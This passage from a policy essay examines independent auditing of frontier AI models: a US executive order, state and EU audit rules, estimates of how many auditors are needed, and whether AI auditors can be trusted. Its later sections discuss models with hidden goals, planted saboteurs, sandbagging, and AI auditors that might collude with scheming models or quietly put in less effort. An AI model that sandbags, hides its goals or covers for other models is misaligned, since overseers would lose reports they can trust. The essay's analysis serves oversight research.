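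Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on the day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing, and part of it resembles a government version of Glasswing. It gave three departments 60 days to create a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying and code security, consults other officials and then decides which models are above a certain threshold and become "covered frontier models".

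Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government together select these partners, who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval.

The executive order allows at most 30 calendar days for review, or about 21 working days, which is roughly the minimum that Charnock and colleagues set for their lowest Access Level. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Even so, a full 30 days would be ten times what Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that companies could come to feel obliged to follow these voluntary steps.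 That might make long reviews before release normal, at least for cyberattacks. The order sets up no similar review for biological weapons or for models that deceive people.

The review would do little to widen public scrutiny. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they aren't required to share them with anyone else. The trusted partners are defenders, as Glasswing's partners are. The order doesn't specify how many partners there should be, what qualifies an organisation, or whether a partner may publish what it learns about the model.

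The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the standard is wrong, no qualified outsider can notice. The objection is largely correct. Several departments develop the measurements together, but the officials the director consults have no veto. A threshold set too high would let a dangerous model skip the review, and the public would not find out.

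Secrecy serves a purpose, because if a test were published, developers would know what to train for and attackers would learn what the newest models can do. Each outsider with special access also adds a way for secrets to leak. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and sorted the risks into seven categories, including theft of the model, stolen login details, and accounts that stay open after a test has ended. Google supported the project, and the project's severity ratings are the participants' judgements, not measurements of frequency. Hurel and colleagues recommend matching the protections to the kind of access rather than excluding outsiders.

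These risks justify hiding the test questions and any weaknesses the tests uncover, but not the qualifications for a trusted partner, since an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a water company must meet certain security rules. Liu proposes that NIST publish these qualifications. For the classified part, Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Their staff already work in secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers.

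Liu's plan would let a second group of experts see the secret material, which is a clear improvement. But these centres already work for the agencies whose judgement they would check, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Foreign governments would gain little, because they still couldn't read the results. A double-blind test might eventually help them, since an allied government could test a model with its own secret questions without getting the weights.

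### What happens when anyone can look

Anyone can download an open-weight model, study its activations, retrain it and publish the results without anyone's approval. If access were the main obstacle to scrutiny, many people should be examining these models.

Bucknall and Trager's analysis gives a rough idea of how many people took the opportunity early on. Of the 66 safety papers they examined, published between 2020 and April 2023, 22 studied only open models. Another 32 studied models that the researchers or their employers had built, six used a commercial interface, and six combined these routes. Academics relied most on open models, using them alone in ten of their 18 papers, compared with seven of 37 papers from companies.

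Even if each of those 22 papers had ten authors and nobody wrote more than one, that would be only 220 people in more than three years. The true number was higher, because the sample includes only papers from five AI organisations and papers that cited them. The field has also grown a lot since. But the figure fits the other evidence that few people do this work, and secrecy can't explain why so few do it on open models.

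Cost and quality explain part of it. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that the best downloadable models were hard to run and still much worse than frontier models. Another had found the largest ones too expensive and complicated to fine-tune. Downloadable models are now months behind the frontier, but they have also grown, so a university may be able to get a nearly current model but lack the computers to run it properly. Subsidised computing might therefore increase scrutiny as much as another access programme would.

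Open weights have still been very useful. UK AISI's sandbagging game and AuditBench both relied on researchers planting faults in an open model, which they could not have done through a customer account. For dangerous capabilities, though, the best-known examiners of open models are those who already test closed ones. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, for example, and its open weights did not bring in a large new group of auditors.

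A model's weights don't show how the company that made it behaved. An expert could know an open model better than any outsider knows GPT-6 Astra and still be unable to audit the open model's developer.

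## How many auditors would be enough

Anyone can study an open-weight model, but few new auditors have come forward, so companies and governments will have to hire and train most of the auditors they want. The number they need depends on how much auditing somebody has to pay for, and so far the law requires developers to buy very little.

### What the rules require

The main European text is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies don't have to follow it, since they can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, with two exceptions listed in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A company can skip the evaluation if it can't find a qualified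 evaluator, or if it can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. The second exception could cover many routine updates, so the code probably creates less work for evaluators than the number of new models suggests.

American states mostly ask for disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that under California's SB 53, a developer's report on a new model must mention the involvement of outside evaluators, "if any". A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes a warning from California's expert report that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that someone independent must check companies' claims.

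New York's RAISE Act included annual independent audits when the governor first signed it, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, but later amendments replaced that text. Under the final version, which takes effect in January 2027, large developers must describe how they use third parties and how much outside evaluators were involved, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

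The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The requirement applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. In July 2026, DLA Piper (2026) described the act as the only American AI law with such a requirement.

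The Illinois auditor gets all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. In a signed report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and name everyone who worked on the audit. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state can fine a developer that skips the audit up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The maximum first fine is no more than Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost.

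This is a narrower audit than the one Brundage and colleagues want. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audit checks companies against their own standards, so a company with a vague safety framework will find it easier to pass. But the same section of the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to check for those too. To do this properly, the auditor has to find out whether the company's safety claims are true, which takes testers as well as compliance staff. The act sets no minimum depth for the audit. It requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but a compliance firm might meet that requirement with very few of them.

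California passed two more laws in September 2026, but neither requires developers to commission an audit. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A court may consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, which gives companies some reason to get one. AB 1405 bars unregistered people from selling or conducting certain AI audits from January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

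Two bills would increase demand for auditors. One, from the New York State Assembly (2026), would bring back annual verification, let the state decide how much access verifiers get, and have the verifier publish the summary. The other, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would have licensed organisations assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks are adequate. According to BillTrack50, it would also override state laws that impose new auditing duties. If Congress passed it before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.

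| Rule | Status | Outside assessment required |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use, for companies that sign | Model evaluations, with two exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force | None, but developers must disclose any |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | None, but developers must disclose any |
| Illinois act | Audits from January 2028 | One compliance audit a year |
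| California SB 813 | Criteria due by January 2028 | None |
| New York bill | Introduced July 2026 | One a year, by state-accredited verifiers from 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Ongoing, by licensed organisations |

If the Illinois law covers eight developers, it requires eight audits a year. The six companies that made the White House pledge have promised one audit each. A few dozen people could probably do all of these audits at a low level of assurance, so the legal minimum is a poor guide to how many auditors it would take to make developers' safety claims trustworthy.

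### A worked example

Suppose instead that specialists test every major release before launch, and that eight developers each make six major releases a year. Each release needs tests in five risk areas, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Four people work on each area for four weeks, which matches the 20 working days in Charnock and colleagues' lowest Access Level. These inputs are illustrative, and doubling any one of them doubles the number of auditors needed.

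8 developers × 6 releases × 5 areas × 4 people × 4 weeks = 3,840 person-weeks

If each person works 44 weeks a year, the work takes about 87 full-time staff. UK AISI alone has more technical staff than that, and there are probably 220 to 680 testers outside the developers worldwide. On this calculation, the world already has enough testers.

The calculation is too generous because it assumes anyone can do any test. A biologist can't usually take over the cyber tests. A team of four that stays in one area can test 11 releases a year, so each area needs five teams to cover all 48 releases, or 100 people across the five areas. If only two teams in the world are good enough in one area, they can cover 22 releases. The other 26 will go without a proper test in that area, however many testers the other four areas have.

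It also assumes that companies spread their releases evenly over the year. Even if each company picked its dates independently, six or more of the eight would have a model in testing at once about 10% of the time, which would take at least 120 people. But companies don't pick their dates independently. OpenAI and Anthropic released comparable models in the same week of September 2026, and the White House pledge gives six companies the same deadline for hiring an auditor. If all eight developers wanted tests in the same month, they would need 160 people. Many of those people would have less work in quiet months but would still need to be paid.

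Company-wide audits would require additional staff. AVERI's budget is about $460,000 per person per year, so the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues give as the minimum price of an AAL-2 audit would pay for roughly two person-years. Eight such audits would need about 17 staff. A more thorough audit, with a dozen people working six months at each company, would need 57.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to withdraw a conclusion automatically when its assumptions no longer hold, which could happen within days. They would combine periodic deep audits with automated monitoring and a new review after each major release or serious incident, so an annual audit would be only part of the work.

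The OpenAI investigation in the summer of 2026 gives a real example of the staff time an incident can take. Three investigators spent six days on it and produced a 91-page report, according to Platformer. They had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the first data had gaps, as a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed out. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigating 50 incidents a year would require another 14 staff if each incident took three people four weeks, including the writing.

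| What the testers and auditors have to cover | Staff |
|---|---|
| Model tests spread evenly, with interchangeable testers | 87 |
| The same tests, with specialists who stay in their own area | 100 |
| The same tests, with all eight developers releasing in one month | 160 |
| Those, plus a thorough company-wide audit of each developer | 217 |
| Those, plus 50 incident investigations | 231 |
| Those, with Britain, the United States and the EU each running their own model tests | 551 |

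The scenario in the last row is extravagant, but governments have reasons to want it. European agencies waited months for access to Mythos, and Britain did not get Mythos 5.1 before release, so neither can count on another country's testers to share what they find.

The higher totals are within the estimated range of existing testers, but those people also build tests, do research and write reports. If they spend a third of their time testing models before release, 220 to 680 people do the work of 73 to 227 full-time testers. That might cover the first row, but it would cover the third only if there are at least 480 testers, slightly above the middle of the range. The field seems to need perhaps two or three times as many people as it has, rather than tens of thousands, and most of the new people would need its scarcest skills.

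### What other industries employ

A different method gives a similar answer. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), compared how nine industries audit risky products or companies, mostly in the United States. The nine were aircraft certification, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity in nuclear power, the electricity grid and government contracting. For each, they recorded who designs the audits, who collects the evidence and who judges it. They also scored how dangerous and uncertain the risks were, how hard it was to check a claim, how sensitive the information was, and how much a few companies dominated the market.

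Government bodies did more of the auditing themselves in fields with serious risks and a few dominant companies, such as aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, while private auditors did most of the work in fields with many products and less potential for harm, such as radio devices. Stein and colleagues scaled each government body's staff to the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. They concluded that a government body auditing advanced AI would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU.

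This method is rough, and Stein and colleagues call their estimate simplistic. Revenue is a poor guide to the amount of auditing needed, because a company can double its sales without releasing another model. The AI industry is also far larger than in 2024, so the same scaling would give a much higher number today, even though the number of leading developers has not grown nearly as fast. The study also describes how industries arrange their audits but doesn't measure whether the audits work.

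Their estimate for a single test may be more useful. They assume that investigating one threat in depth could take up to a dozen auditors. With 12 people per area instead of four, the worked example needs 262 staff instead of 87. So the two methods roughly agree if every test is thorough. But the worked example counts testers for the whole world, while the hundreds of auditors that Stein and colleagues estimate would all work for one government. CAISSI and the EU AI Office each have far fewer testers than that.

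Technical staff also make up a larger share of the workforce where a government body examines a complex product itself. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), over 70% of auditing team members are technical specialists, compared with about 40% of all staff at UK AISI. The comparison isn't exact, because the FDA figure leaves out the rest of the agency.

### Whether more auditors would make AI safer

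The argument for training more auditors is that they will search more, find more faults and get developers to fix them, which will make AI safer, but each of these steps can fail.

More auditors can do more testing only if developers give them access to the models. Another 50 testers would not have gotten UK AISI early access to Mythos 5.1. A larger team at Apollo would still have had three days with GPT-6 Astra, so it could have run more tests in parallel, but not a test that takes two weeks to build.

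There is decent evidence that more searching finds more faults, at least up to a point. Anthropic's AI agents identified a hidden objective about three times as often when the company pooled their findings. But researchers missed some planted faults with every method they tried, and adding people who use the same methods won't help much.

Fast growth also lowers average experience. If the number of auditors doubles in a year, half of them have less than a year of experience, and the other half spend some of their time teaching. This matters more than it would in most professions, because a weak auditor's clean report looks just like a good auditor's.

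A developer also has to act on what the auditors find. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after UK AISI broke them. But by late May, the maintainers of open-source software had fixed only about 6% of the flaws that Anthropic reported through Project Glasswing. An Illinois auditor will recommend improvements, but the act's audit provisions don't oblige the developer to adopt them. The factories in Gujarat did cut their pollution after audits became more honest, but their regulator could penalise them.

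Fixing faults should make a model safer, unless the audit leads people to use it for more risky work. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of a serious fault, and testing would find and fix that fault half the time. The chance that customers get a faulty model falls to 15%. If the clean report then persuades them to use the model for twice as much risky work, the expected harm is the same as before the audit. Nobody has measured how strongly audits affect the use of AI, so this is only a possibility. Auditors can reduce the danger by stating plainly what they did not test.

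More auditors would probably make AI somewhat safer, but the gain would be much smaller if nothing else changes. A government with money for 50 new testers might get more from 30 testers and a legal right to test each major model for three weeks.

### Government inspectors or private firms

Stein and colleagues propose that government bodies, or experts they appoint, test models for the most dangerous abilities. These tests can reveal how to build a weapon or attack a network, and the deeper ones require grey-box or white-box access. Government staff can hold security clearances, don't depend on developers for their income, and can have a legal right to enter. The usual objection, that a government body can't expand quickly when demand rises, matters less in AI because only a handful of companies build frontier models.

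A small body of this kind would be cheap by government standards. One hundred testers at UK AISI's top salary of about $195,000 would cost about $19.5 million a year before computing and overheads. That is nearly twice CAISSI's whole budget, but about a fifth of the $100 million that Representative Obernolte thinks the centre needs. The larger problem is political, because if a country has only one body that can test models and the government tells it to stop publishing, nobody else can do the work. CAISSI's experience since June 2026 makes this a serious objection.

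Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, commercial and nonprofit, under a public "auditor of auditors", because they don't want to rely entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, staff and speed. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act for a similar reason. The bill licenses verifiers to judge whether a company's framework is adequate and doesn't write detailed technical standards into law, so the standards can change as AI does. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, expects the bill to create a competitive market. These supporters are not fully independent of one another, since Brundage's co-authors include people from Fathom and King's organisation.

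The market would have perhaps eight customers, who all know each other, so a verifier that lost two of them would lose a quarter of its possible business. Competition could easily reward leniency, and a licence helps only if the licensing body is willing to revoke it. An earlier draft of the federal bill called for audits twice a year and gave verifiers a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The shield would protect a small nonprofit that could not survive a lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster, but it would also remove one of the reasons a verifier has to be careful.

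The FRONTIER Act would require more of verifiers than Illinois requires of auditors. An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its framework, which an experienced compliance auditor could largely do from records and interviews. A verifier under the federal bill would have to judge whether the framework would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Few people could make that judgment well, and those who could would disagree with each other.

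A mix of private and government auditing is probably best, as Stein and colleagues also recommend. They would have private firms, under public supervision, do governance audits, security audits and standard black-box tests, because those methods are more settled and the information involved is less dangerous, except in some security work. Governments would run the most sensitive model tests.

It also matters whether governments or private auditors gain experience first. In aviation, medical products and several kinds of cybersecurity, Stein and colleagues found that government bodies learned from continued access to companies' information, which helped them write standard guidelines, and private auditors later took over some of the work. American lawmakers are mostly trying to start with private auditors. Illinois will require private audits in 2028, when its own officials may never have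 seen one done and will have little basis for telling a good report from a bad one. UK AISI has had more of the experience that usually comes first, but it has no power to demand access.

### Whether the science is ready

Some people doubt that audits are worth requiring yet. At a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called an auditor registry "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors. Bennett warned that a registry without them would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust", according to a hearing summary from Citizen Portal. The Chamber represents businesses that would have to pay for audits, but its concern is reasonable. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and no such standards exist for testing whether a model is dangerous. UK AISI judged the science too young for anyone to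 certify a system as safe.

The objection applies much more to some parts of an audit than to others. Nobody can yet prove that a model has no hidden goal, but an auditor can establish whether the model a company tested is the one it sells, whether managers followed the release rule, and whether the company left out unfavourable results. These checks use methods that auditors in other fields have used for decades. They would also expose some of the most likely failures at a company rushing to launch.

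Waiting for the science would also keep auditors from learning much of what they need to know, because that information is inside the companies. If no outsider examines training logs or incident records until standards exist, the people writing the standards will have to do so without having seen any. A more reasonable response to the Chamber is to require audits now and limit what auditors may conclude. Auditors could report that the company followed its release rule and that they found no serious weakness in three weeks of testing, without certifying that the model is safe.

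### Whether AI could do the work

All these staff numbers are based on people doing the testing. AI systems already do part of it, and if they could do most of it, the shortage of auditors might end before anyone trained a few hundred more.

Auditing experiments have had mixed results. AuditBench's AI agent missed the hidden behaviour in about four in ten investigations, even with its best tools. GPT-6 Astra found almost every flaw planted in small medical models but also raised many false alarms. In the test with three planted saboteurs, an automated auditor exposed only one by itself, and Sam Bowman found the other two by reading the conversations it had collected.

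That last case is probably the best guide to what automation can do now. Reading all 2,100 conversations at five minutes each would take 175 hours. The automated auditor held the conversations and ranked them, so the audit still needed an expert, but one could finish in an afternoon.

Automation also costs money, which the company under investigation may supply. The OpenAI investigation used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to a report quoted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues gave for an entire AAL-1 audit. An investigator who relies on AI to do the reading needs far more free computing than one who reads unaided, and the developer can withhold it.

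The investigators used a model from the same family as the agents that carried out the attack. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that this method "would fail catastrophically" if the models were scheming together. There is no evidence that the model protected those agents in this case, but an auditor can't assume a model is honest when the audit is meant partly to test its honesty.

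An AI auditor could also put in less effort without anyone noticing, because its report would look the same as one from a careful audit that found no problems. In UK AISI's sandbagging game, skilled people had trouble telling which models were doing badly on purpose.

Reading a model's written reasoning can help, but only when it contains relevant evidence. Bowman caught one saboteur partly because its private reasoning mentioned a hidden goal. A more capable saboteur might not write its goal down, and a more capable AI auditor might not show why it cleared a model.

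Auditors can deal with some of this. They can use a model from a different developer, if the company under audit will let a rival's model read its records. They can plant faults to measure how many the AI auditor catches, and mix in models without faults to see how often it raises a false alarm. People can also repeat a sample of the AI auditor's work.

In the worked example, testers examine 240 combinations of release and risk area a year. If AI tested all of them and people repeated one in ten from scratch, the repeats would take 384 person-weeks, or about nine full-time staff instead of 87. Those nine would have to cover all five risk areas and be good enough to find what the AI had missed. They would also need a way to stay in practice when only AI did the other nine-tenths of the work, which testers now learn from.
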